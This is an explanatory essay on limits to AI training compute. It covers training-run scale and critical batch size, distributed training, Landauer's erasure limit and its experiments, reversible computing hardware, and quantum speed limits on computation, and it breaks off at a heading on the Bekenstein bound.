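Training runs have grown about as fast as the forecast assumed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018 and about 18 times the largest run known in late 2024. Growth since late 2024 averages slightly less than fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth since 2020. Epoch's summary still lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run.

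吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for Astra's initial training. If 100,000 chips each averaged 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they would take 104 days to perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published chip count and FLOP total are therefore consistent with a run of about the length Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed.

Latency can hardly have mattered at this scale. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but at 20 tokens per parameter, 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train about 2.7 trillion parameters on 55 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, each update would take 0.66 seconds. The minimum of 3.6 milliseconds is about 0.5% of that.

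In 2024 Epoch expected training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. Its own figures imply about four, since they require a 400-fold increase at a growth rate of four to five times a year. Astra's run was about 22 times smaller than this threshold, and fivefold annual growth would close the gap in the second half of 2028. No run has yet been large enough to show whether chips become inefficient at that scale.

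Single sites will soon be large enough for such a test. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so three months of that capacity would be about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses companies were discussing for 2030 would allow runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a range that lies mostly above the threshold.

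So far, chip supply and competing uses for chips have limited training runs more than data movement has. An Epoch researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI also used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, a choice that Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes partly to market pressure to release sooner.

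Longer training runs would ease both limits, but runs may not keep getting longer. Increases in run length account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that this source of growth could end around 2027. Developers would then have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate, and they would run into the problems of moving data sooner.

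### New measurements of the critical batch size

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called the growth of the critical batch size a crucial question that had received little attention. Researchers have since studied it more closely, and most of their findings favour larger batches.

A few days before the Epoch article, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published measurements on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, which showed the critical batch size growing as D⁰·⁴⁷, where D is the number of training tokens. When Epoch AI used this rule instead of the sixth-root rule, the point at which chips start to become inefficient rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With the number of layers growing as N⁰·²⁷, the same rule raises the latency limit from 2 × 10³¹ to above 10³⁴ FLOP, though this is a very long extrapolation from small models.

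*Power Lines* also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, D. It quotes the earlier result for a 302-million-parameter model as 22.91 × D⁰·⁴⁷. This gives 66 million tokens for a run on 55 trillion, about 16 times the 4 million in the simple calculation. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (July 2026) reported that the number of updates needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. Training a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter therefore lengthens the run but also allows larger batches, which offset part of the added time.

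*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) provides a small independent check. It reports training one model on 10.4 billion tokens with batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 up to a batch size of 1 million and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million. The rule from *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for this run, so batches somewhat larger than that did little harm.

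*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during a run, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them as the model improves. Under the paper's assumptions, the best fixed batch size is the average critical size over the run. A batch size that wastes few tokens may still not give the best final model, so *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats the *optimal* batch size as a separate quantity.

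### Faster links, sparse models and depth

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. They started from H100s in groups of eight, with fast NVLink connections inside each group and slower ones between groups. The table gives the training run size, in FLOP, at which efficiency starts to fall.

| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
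| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latencies cut to a tenth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Neither improvement achieves much without the other. NVIDIA has since enlarged its fast groups from 8 chips to 72, a step towards the third row, but latency has not fallen in proportion.

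A sparse model, or mixture of experts, has many alternative blocks (the experts) in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of the largest models now work this way. In the simplest case, with eight experts and one in use per token, the latency formula allows the same 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, but the largest possible training run uses an eighth of the compute. If sparsity also allows larger batches, this compute limit rises. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the square root of the number of experts, which exactly cancels the reduction. They had little evidence for this and did not know whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for sparse models.

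Wider models with fewer layers would shorten the chain inside each update. If developers could keep the number of layers constant while batches grew as expected, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude. Nobody had published a good measurement of how much this would reduce performance. Some developers may instead be lengthening the chain. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) describes the model of that name as "lightly looped". A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so its chain is longer than its number of layers suggests. Doubling the chain's length would cut the latency limit by three quarters.

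### Reinforcement learning with long answers

The formula covers training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its answers, one token after another, before it can learn from them. At the ceiling of about 1,100 tokens per second calculated earlier for a 100-layer model, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 90 seconds, 25,000 times the 3.6-millisecond minimum for an update on existing text. Three months would allow about 88,000 such rounds in sequence, or about 4,700 at the more usual speed of 60 tokens per second.

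Present methods can work within these limits. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero reasoning model with roughly 10,000 updates, which would take ten and a half days at 90 seconds each. But each update takes longer when the task is longer. If each attempt takes an agent a full day, three months allow only about 90 rounds of learning from one attempt before starting the next.

More chips let the model make more attempts per round, which, like using larger batches, helps up to a point. Developers can also keep chips busy by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model while the newest version generates more. The model then learns from attempts that don't quite match its current behaviour, and the mismatch becomes a larger problem as attempts get longer.

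### Training across distant sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can divide a training run among several. Chips that share a multiplication have to stay close together, because they exchange results hundreds of times per update. Groups of chips that process different parts of a batch combine their results only once per update, so they can be at different sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, across several data centres.

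Distance would cause little delay in a run like the one estimated for Astra. A round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes about 10 milliseconds in solid fibre, or 1.5 per cent of an update lasting 0.66 seconds. Bandwidth is the harder problem, because at 2 bytes for each of 2.7 trillion parameters, every site would have to send about 44 trillion bits per update, or 66 trillion bits per second. Larger batches would also help here. Ten times as many tokens per update would reduce the rate to 6.6 trillion bits per second.

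Distance would become a serious obstacle near the latency limit, where an update lasts 3.6 milliseconds. Even if the chips needed no time to calculate, a signal in solid fibre could travel to a site at most about 370 kilometres away and back in that time. Hollow-core fibre would extend this distance to about 540 kilometres.

Developers can train a model on several groups of chips without exchanging results between the groups at every update. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such method, DiLoCo, on small language models. Eight groups of chips each made 500 updates independently before combining their results, and the final model was as good as one trained with an exchange at every update. Exchanging results less often makes distant sites much easier to use, but each group must still make its own updates one after another.

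## The energy cost of erasing a bit, and reversible computing

A training run at the latency limit would need more electricity than the world now uses, mostly because of the way present chips work. Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing, but it applies only to steps that destroy information. In lectures in 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer at a given temperature must give off heat, as Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, recount. In 1961 Landauer answered that erasing one bit must release at least

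Q = kT ln 2

of heat. Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### A memory made of one particle

Imagine a box that contains a single gas particle and has a removable partition in the middle. The particle is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1, and the box exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. To erase the bit, an operator must leave the particle on the left, wherever it was before:

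1. Remove the partition, so that the particle moves through the whole box.
2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle.
3. Put the partition back in the middle and withdraw the piston.

A single particle in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. Halving the volume from V to V/2 therefore takes work of

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

The energy of such a gas depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so all the work leaves the box as heat.

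No procedure can release less heat. Physical entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely microscopic states. Erasure halves the number of places where the particle might be, so the entropy of the box falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Heat Q raises it by Q/T, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

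The limit applies to a procedure that has to work for both values of the bit. An operator who knows that the particle is on the right can slide the partition and the right-hand wall to the left together, which keeps the particle's volume constant and in principle takes no work. Flipping a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, because only steps that merge states have one, and a flip keeps the two possible states distinct.

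### Physical entropy and Shannon's entropy

When the microscopic states have unequal probabilities p, the physical entropy is −k Σ p ln p. This is Shannon's formula multiplied by k ln 2, which converts bits to joules per kelvin. Erasing a memory with a Shannon entropy of H bits therefore releases at least H × kT ln 2 of heat. For a record of the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, H is 0.469 bits per toss, so the minimum heat is 0.469 kT ln 2 per toss. A computer could compress a record of 1,000 such tosses to about 469 bits without losing information and then erase only those bits.

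Shannon entropy applies to any set of probabilities, including those of letters in a book, and involves no temperature, whereas physical entropy includes the motions of all the atoms. The atoms in a gram of silicon have an entropy of about 0.7 joules per kelvin at room temperature, and a terabyte of random data stored in it would add less than a ten-billionth of a joule per kelvin.

The energy needed to erase a bit resolved a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867 about an imaginary demon that sorts gas molecules. In Leo Szilard's 1929 version, a partition divides a box containing a single particle. The demon observes which half the particle is in and places a piston against the partition on the empty side. When the demon removes the partition, the particle pushes the piston outwards and does kT ln 2 of work, using only heat from the surroundings. Repeating this would turn heat into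 work without limit, which the second law forbids. Léon Brillouin thought that the observation must use energy. Bennett showed in 1982 that observation can in principle use no energy, but that clearing the demon's memory for the next round takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

### Experiments

Nobody tested Landauer's limit directly until 2012, when Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon erased a bit stored in the position of a glass bead, 2 micrometres wide, in water. A laser switched rapidly between two nearby points that each attracted the bead, so the bead sat in one of two wells with a barrier between them. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that the bead was equally likely to start in either well, which gave the memory an entropy of k ln 2.

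To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier, moved the water to drag the bead towards one well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded movements and the forces on it. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) later reported in *Information and thermodynamics* that the average heat approached the Landauer limit as the cycles became longer. Cycles lasting a few seconds released several times the limit, and only those lasting tens of seconds came close to it. Some individual runs released less than the limit, because it applies to the average.

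The bead sometimes ended in the wrong well. If erasure works 90 per cent of the time, the memory still has 0.469 bits of entropy afterwards, so the minimum heat is only 0.531 kT ln 2. Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer avoided this problem in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). Their two wells existed only in software. A camera tracked a bead in water, and electrodes pushed it as real wells would have, which gave much finer control. In slow cycles the work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, consistent with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. They also ran cycles with similar movements that left the bead equally likely to be in either well. These needed almost no work, so the work in the erasure cycles came from reducing the number of possible states, not from moving the bead.

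In 2016, Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues measured the energy lost in erasing bits stored in magnets less than 100 nanometres wide. Each magnet can point in either of two directions, like the bits on a hard disk. To erase the bits, the team used one magnetic field to lower the energy barrier between the directions and another to push the magnets towards one of them. They tracked the magnetisation with reflected laser light as the fields changed, and calculated that each cycle lost about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is about 45 per cent above the Landauer limit, but within two standard deviations of it. They changed the fields slowly, so the experiment did not measure how much more energy faster erasure would take.

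Fast erasure costs more because friction grows with speed. According to *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025), any erasure in a finite time releases more heat than the limit. Bormashenko (2024), in *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, gives a formula for a slowly driven two-state quantum memory:

W ≈ kT(ln 2 + π²/(4Γτ)),

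where τ is the duration and Γ is the rate at which the memory reaches the temperature of its surroundings. If τ is 100 times 1/Γ, the cost is 4 per cent above the limit. At 10 times 1/Γ it is about 36 per cent above.

Taking seconds to erase a bit therefore reflects how slowly a bead moves in water, not a fundamental requirement. In 2021 Salambô Dago and colleagues in Lyon used a tiny vibrating beam, which meets far less friction, and came within 1 per cent of the limit in a tenth of a second. Even faster erasure leaves no time for heat to escape, so the memory warms up and becomes harder to compress. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) studies the work needed as erasure passes between the slow and fast regimes.

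The limit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, so cooling lowers it. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory based on one tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the memory uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269 °C, but that refrigeration removes much of its claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

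Refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the lower limit saves. A perfect refrigerator at 4.15 kelvins needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat to a room at 300 kelvins, so each joule released in the cold requires about 72 joules in total. The erasure limit is also about 72 times higher at 300 kelvins than at 4.15 kelvins, because it is proportional to temperature. The minimum energy per erased bit, including cooling, is therefore exactly the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators at this temperature need several hundred joules or more for each joule of heat they remove.

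### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that no one has properly proved Landauer's principle. He and John Earman pointed out in the late 1990s that the usual defence against Maxwell's demon is circular if the principle rests on the second law, since the demon is a thought experiment meant to challenge that law. Bennett accepted in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but considered it useful because it explains where the demon's plan fails.

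Other derivations do not assume the second law. Bormashenko reproduces one by Barbara Piechocinska, which starts with a memory in one of two wells and surroundings at a fixed temperature, and uses the laws of motion to show that erasing the bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. This only partly answers the objection that the argument is circular, because the derivation assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory.

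Norton also objects to treating an unknown bit as if it had extra entropy. Until the operator removes the partition, the particle is in one half of the box, whether or not anyone knows which. On his view, entropy increases when the partition is removed and the particle spreads into the empty half without doing any work. He argues that the heat comes from this wasteful step, and that Landauer did not prove every erasure procedure must include one. Defenders of Landauer's limit, such as James Ladyman, reply that the probabilities describe how often a device receives each value. A device that uses the same steps for both values cannot use information about which one it received, and the limit applies to its average heat over many uses.

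An experiment supports the defenders' use of Shannon's formula. In *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017), Gavrilov, Raphaël Chétrite and Bechhoefer used their feedback trap to erase a fraction of a bit. The least work needed to do this matched the change in Shannon entropy for a memory with two states.

Norton later argued that a piston light enough to respond to one particle would itself shake randomly, and that a process with no driving force would be as likely to run backwards as forwards. Norton calculated that giving a step 20 to 1 odds of finishing requires creating at least k ln 20 of entropy, about 3k, which is more than four times k ln 2. The experiments do not settle this, because they counted only the heat from the bead or magnet, not the far larger amounts of energy that the lasers, cameras and electromagnets used.

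This objection suggests that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is higher than kT ln 2, which would make it harder to compute with almost no energy. A computer could reduce the extra energy per bit by driving many bits with one signal. If a million bits share a driver that creates even 1,000k of entropy per step, each bit's share is 0.001k.

### Why reliable bits need tens of kT

A memory also has to keep its bit until someone wants to change it. Random thermal motion makes a bit with an energy barrier E flip at a rate of roughly

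f e^(−E/kT),

where f is the number of attempts per second, about a billion for a small magnet. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the bit would flip 500 million times a second. To last ten years on average, it needs a barrier of about 40 kT. For a disk with a trillion such bits to go ten years with about one flip, the barrier must be 68 kT. Processors need similar margins. A chip with ten billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second needs about 61 kT per operation to average one thermal error a year.

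The Lyon team raised and lowered a barrier of several kT slowly enough to recover most of the energy, so a barrier's height is not in itself the amount of energy lost. Ordinary chips instead represent a bit as charge on a small capacitor and turn the stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes.

Dynamic random-access memory, the main memory in most computers, may be unable to reach the Landauer limit even when it works slowly. *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) analyses how this depends on the size of the capacitor in each memory cell. A large capacitor can hold many different amounts of charge, and part of the energy escapes as heat during discharge, however slowly the circuit operates. As the capacitor shrinks, each electron makes a more significant difference to the charge, until the cell effectively has only two states and its theoretical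 efficiency rises to the Landauer limit. The analysis leaves out the energy needed to read the cell.

### What stochastic thermodynamics adds

Landauer's limit is calculated from the start and end of a process, and it assumes that engineers can use any process in between. Stochastic thermodynamics, a field developed since the 1990s, covers small systems that change quickly and under constraints. In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues argue that this makes the field much more relevant than the original limit, which they call "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers".

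The central quantity is the entropy production,

σ = ΔS + Q/kT,

where ΔS is the change in the system's entropy in units of k. It can never be negative. For a random bit that a machine erases, ΔS is −ln 2, so setting σ to zero gives Landauer's limit. Any σ above zero is extra heat, in units of kT.

One source of extra heat is speed. Under certain conditions, σ is at least

(Σ |p₀ − p₁|)² / 2A,

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each state before and after, and A is the average number of jumps between states during the process. Erasing a random bit changes the probabilities from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0, so the sum is 1. If the bit jumps back and forth 50 times on average, the extra heat can be as little as 0.01 kT. If it makes only the jumps it needs, one in half of all cases, A is ½ and the extra heat is at least kT, more than the Landauer limit itself. A faster process leaves less time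 for jumps, unless the designer can make the jumps more frequent.

Another source of extra heat is a wrong assumption about the data. Suppose engineers design an eraser to be perfectly efficient for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, but 90 per cent of the bits it receives are 1. The extra heat per bit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, 0.531 bits, multiplied by kT ln 2. Adding the unavoidable 0.469 kT ln 2 gives a total of kT ln 2 per bit. This total is the cross-entropy multiplied by kT ln 2, and the same divergence measures the space a compressor wastes when it uses the wrong model of the data.

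This mismatch cost affects every chip with a clock. A clocked circuit repeats the same physical process each cycle, while the probabilities of its internal states change as the calculation proceeds. The process can match those probabilities in at most some of the cycles, so it wastes energy in the others. Erasing related bits separately also wastes energy. If one bit is a copy of another, the pair has only one bit of entropy, but erasing them one at a time releases 2 kT ln 2 of heat.

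Precision also requires dissipation. For a system in a steady state, the entropy production σ is at least twice the square of a current's average divided by its variance. A current whose standard deviation is 1 per cent of its average therefore needs a σ of at least 20,000, which means at least 20,000 kT of heat.

Wolpert and colleagues attribute almost all the heat from real computers to entropy production of these kinds. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions, come within an order of magnitude of Landauer's limit. The theory does not yet explain why cells come so much closer to the limit than chips do. Most of its exact results concern small circuits and simple abstract machines.

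### When forgetting saves energy

A machine that acts on its surroundings can sometimes recover more energy by discarding information. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, study a loop in which an agent makes an observation S, takes an action A, and causes the next observation. The same physical memory cell carries the observation to the agent and the action back. If M is what the agent remembers, the most work it can extract per round is on average

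H(A|M) − H(S|M),

in units of kT ln 2. The agent gains when the cell arrives in a predictable state and leaves in an unpredictable one, as Szilard's demon gains from a particle whose position it knows.

In the simplest example, the environment returns observation 0 after action 0, and 0 or 1 at random after action 1. An agent that chooses 0 about 71 per cent of the time and keeps no record of its choices has 0.872 bits of uncertainty about its action and 0.601 about the observation, so it gains about 0.27 kT ln 2 of energy per round. An agent that remembers its action predicts the next observation better, but its uncertainty about the action, H(A|M), is then zero, so it can never gain energy.

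Fiderer and colleagues prove that environments exist in which the most energy-efficient agent must forget some of its past actions. If actions have no effect on later observations, the most efficient agent is one that predicts as well as possible. A University of Innsbruck press release, idw's *The price of remembering* (2026), gives the example of a robot that forgets how hard it pushed a door, although remembering would help it predict the door's movement. The release's headline, that AI must learn to forget to be as energy-efficient as possible, is much broader than the theorem. The theorem also does not establish how much energy it takes to store a bit, and Fiderer and colleagues describe its relevance to AI as speculative and long-term.

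### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic destroys information at almost every step. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, they contain 2 bits of information and the output contains only 0.811, so discarding the inputs releases at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, acts on three bits, a, b and w. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips w if a and b are both 1. If w starts at 0, it becomes a AND b, and applying the gate again resets it to 0. Such gates can perform any calculation, but they fill the memory with intermediate results. Erasing those results would use as much energy as computing with irreversible gates.

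Bennett's 1973 solution was to compute the answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results. The table shows this for the AND of three bits, a, b and c, which all stay 1 throughout. The two work bits, w and x, start at 0.

| Step | w | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute w = a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute x = w AND c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
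| Copy x to the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute w | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copying a bit onto a blank one loses no information, because the original can be used to undo the copy. At the end, the machine holds its inputs and the answer, and the work bits are blank again without any erasure.

The method takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation. In its simplest form it also needs a new work bit for every step, so a trillion-step calculation might need a trillion extra bits. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use much less memory by splitting the calculation into segments and clearing some checkpoints early. With two segments, the computer runs the first half, runs the second half, and then runs the first half backward to clear the middle checkpoint, which makes three runs of half the calculation. Splitting each half again in the same way, to ten levels, gives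 2¹⁰ = 1,024 segments and requires 3¹⁰ = 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times the original work, but needs room for only 11 checkpoints instead of 1,024.

The inputs still take up memory. Wolpert and colleagues stress that a full cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, must dissipate energy even if the calculation itself dissipates none. The amount depends on the length of the input and the answer, not on the number of steps. For a million-step calculation on 100 bits, erasing the input takes relatively little energy. Wolpert and colleagues add that logical and thermodynamic reversibility are independent. A logically reversible program saves no energy on an ordinary chip, because the chip releases heat at every switch whatever the program does.

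### Why slow switching saves energy

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also move charge gradually. In an ordinary chip, a switch connects a capacitor of capacitance C to a supply at a fixed voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV, so it provides an energy of CV². The capacitor stores half of this, and the other half heats the wires and transistors, however low their resistance. When the bit changes back, the stored half becomes heat as well.

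Raising the supply voltage gradually avoids most of the loss. If the voltage rises steadily over a time τ, much longer than RC for a circuit of resistance R, the current is CV/τ. The heat is then

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) CV².

With τ equal to 100 RC, the heat is 1 per cent of CV² instead of 50 per cent. Lowering the voltage at the same slow rate returns the stored energy to the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. It depends on reversible logic because a circuit can discharge a capacitor gradually only if it still holds a record of whether the capacitor is charged. Without that record, it must connect the capacitor to a fixed voltage, which dissipates energy as heat.

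Magnetic bits have a similar trade-off between speed and energy. In *Optimal Control Drives Ultrafast and Energy‐Efficient Magnetization Switching*, Badarneh, Cai and Santos (2026) simulated magnets made of atom-thin layers. An ordinary pulse applies a constant field against the magnetisation until it reverses. Their pulses continually change direction to keep the field at right angles to the magnetisation and use its natural rotation. Past the halfway point, the magnet tends to settle into its new direction by itself. For a switch taking about 2 nanoseconds, the calculated peak field was 9.6 millitesla, compared with 329 millitesla for the ordinary method.

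For a magnet 5 nanometres square, the energy fell from 356 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) at 0.2 nanoseconds to about 9 at 6 nanoseconds and 1.91 at 25 nanoseconds. Even 1.91 femtojoules is about 670,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. That figure is uncertain because Badarneh and colleagues assumed a resistance of 1 ohm for the device that produces the field, and designed the pulses for a temperature of absolute zero. Landauer's principle sets no minimum for the operation they simulated, because the magnet's starting direction is known. The simulations do indicate how much energy better pulses could save.

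### Reversible hardware and its difficulties

In the 1990s a group at MIT built several small reversible chips, including a processor called Pendulum. Superconducting circuits are another option because they have almost no resistance. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a four-bit processor from more than 20,000 superconducting switches that change state gradually. They estimated that such circuits could use about one-eightieth as much energy as conventional ones, even including refrigeration.

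Vaire Computing, a start-up based in London and Seattle, is trying to make reversible computing practical in ordinary silicon. Michael Frank, who had worked on the MIT chips as a student, joined it in 2024. Its first test chip, Ice River, used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process and combined adiabatic circuits with a resonator, which raises and lowers the voltage rhythmically and recovers energy from the circuits. In 2025 the company reported a net energy saving of less than a factor of two. An ordinary circuit can save almost as much by running at three-quarters of its voltage, because switching energy scales with the square of the voltage and 0.75² is about 0.56. Vaire hopes to eventually reach a factor of about 4,000.

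The resonator is one reason the gain is hard to achieve. A resonator with a quality factor of 10 loses about half its energy in each cycle, however efficient the logic is. Losing less than 1 per cent requires a quality factor of several hundred, which is difficult to reach with coils small enough to fit on a chip.

Slow operation also gives transistors more time to leak current. Suppose an operation that lasts τ nanoseconds loses 1/τ units of energy through resistance and 0.01τ through leakage. At 1 nanosecond the total is 1.01 units, and at 10 nanoseconds it is 0.2. At 100 nanoseconds it is back to 1.01, nearly all of it leakage. Slowing down from 1 nanosecond therefore cuts the loss by at most about a factor of five in this example. A larger gain requires transistors that leak less, and these usually switch more slowly.

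Only more hardware can make up for the lower speed. If every operation takes ten times as long and uses a tenth of the energy, ten chips do as much work per second as one faster chip, using a tenth of the power in total. Each of the ten also needs extra area for reversible gates and intermediate results. This could be worthwhile for parallel work if electricity costs much more than chips. Extra chips don't speed up serial steps, so a single chain of thought would take ten times as long.

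Errors bring back some of the erasure that reversible computing avoids. When a machine corrects an error, it must record which bit was wrong and later erase that record. If one operation in a billion fails at random, the record contains about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per operation, so the minimum heat from erasing it is tiny. Frequent errors are far more serious. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 1996 that noise soon overwhelms a reversible computer with no supply of fresh blank bits, because the number of useful steps grows only as the logarithm of the machine's size. A long reversible calculation on imperfect hardware therefore needs a steady supply of blank bits, which the machine can replenish only by erasing used ones.

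## Quantum and gravitational ceilings on speed and memory

A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid the Landauer limit on heat, but it would still need energy, because a physical system in its lowest energy state never changes. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change. Quantum mechanics and gravity together limit how much information fits in a given space.

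### How energy limits the rate of change

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The 0 and 1 of an ordinary bit have to be orthogonal, or the computer would sometimes misread them, so flipping a bit means moving from one state to an orthogonal one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this takes a time of at least

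t = h/(4E),

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

The proof is short. A system with one definite energy does not visibly change, so a changing system must be in a combination of several energies. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, a component with energy Eₙ has turned through an angle x = 2πEₙt/h. The new state is orthogonal to the original one only if the average of cos x and the average of sin x, weighted by the probability of each energy, are both zero. For any x that is not negative,

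cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging both sides and setting the two averages to zero leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E).

A system in an equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E reaches the limit exactly. After a time h/(4E), the phase of the zero-energy state has not changed and the phase of the other has advanced by half a turn, so their cosines, 1 and −1, cancel.

One joule allows at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10³³, changes per second. An electron with an average energy of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is typical of chemical bonds, needs at least 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per change.

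The figure of 6 × 10³³ applies to a system that switches back and forth between two states. A long computation passes through many different states, and its limit is half as high. Margolus (2021), in *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics*, explains this by comparison with radio signals, where carrying more distinct values per second takes a wider range of frequencies. A system that goes through N orthogonal states in a repeating cycle of length T needs at least N different energies, spaced h/T apart and equally weighted. Their average is at least (N − 1)h/(2T), so each step takes at least

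T/N = ((N − 1)/N) × h/(2E).

A system with average energy E above its ground state needs a time of at least h/(4E) to move from one distinguishable state to the next if it alternates between two states, where h is Planck's constant. If it cycles through many states, the minimum time per step approaches h/(2E). Margolus and Levitin therefore calculated that one extra joule could add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second to a computer's speed.

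Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had found a similar limit in 1945, h/(4ΔE), where ΔE is the spread of the system's energies. Their limit allowed a system with a small average energy to change very quickly, because its spread could still be enormous. The 1998 theorem ruled this out by using average energy to limit speed. Levitin and Toffoli combined the two limits in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009). A system can reach the combined limit exactly only if its energy spread equals its average energy.

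### Bremermann's earlier limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed that no machine or living thing could process more than about mc²/h bits per second, where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's whole age, would process about 10⁹² bits, too few to try every combination of 310 on-off switches. Bremermann concluded that hard problems would need cleverer methods than trying every possibility.

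Bremermann's number is close to the modern one, but *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports critics' objections that he misread the uncertainty principle for energy and time and overlooked that different states can have the same energy. Margolus and Levitin add that earlier limits based on average energy applied to sending bits, not to a system's own rate of change. Their theorem allows about twice as many changes per second as Bremermann's formula for a system that runs through many states, and four times as many for one that alternates between two.

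### The Bekenstein bound on memory

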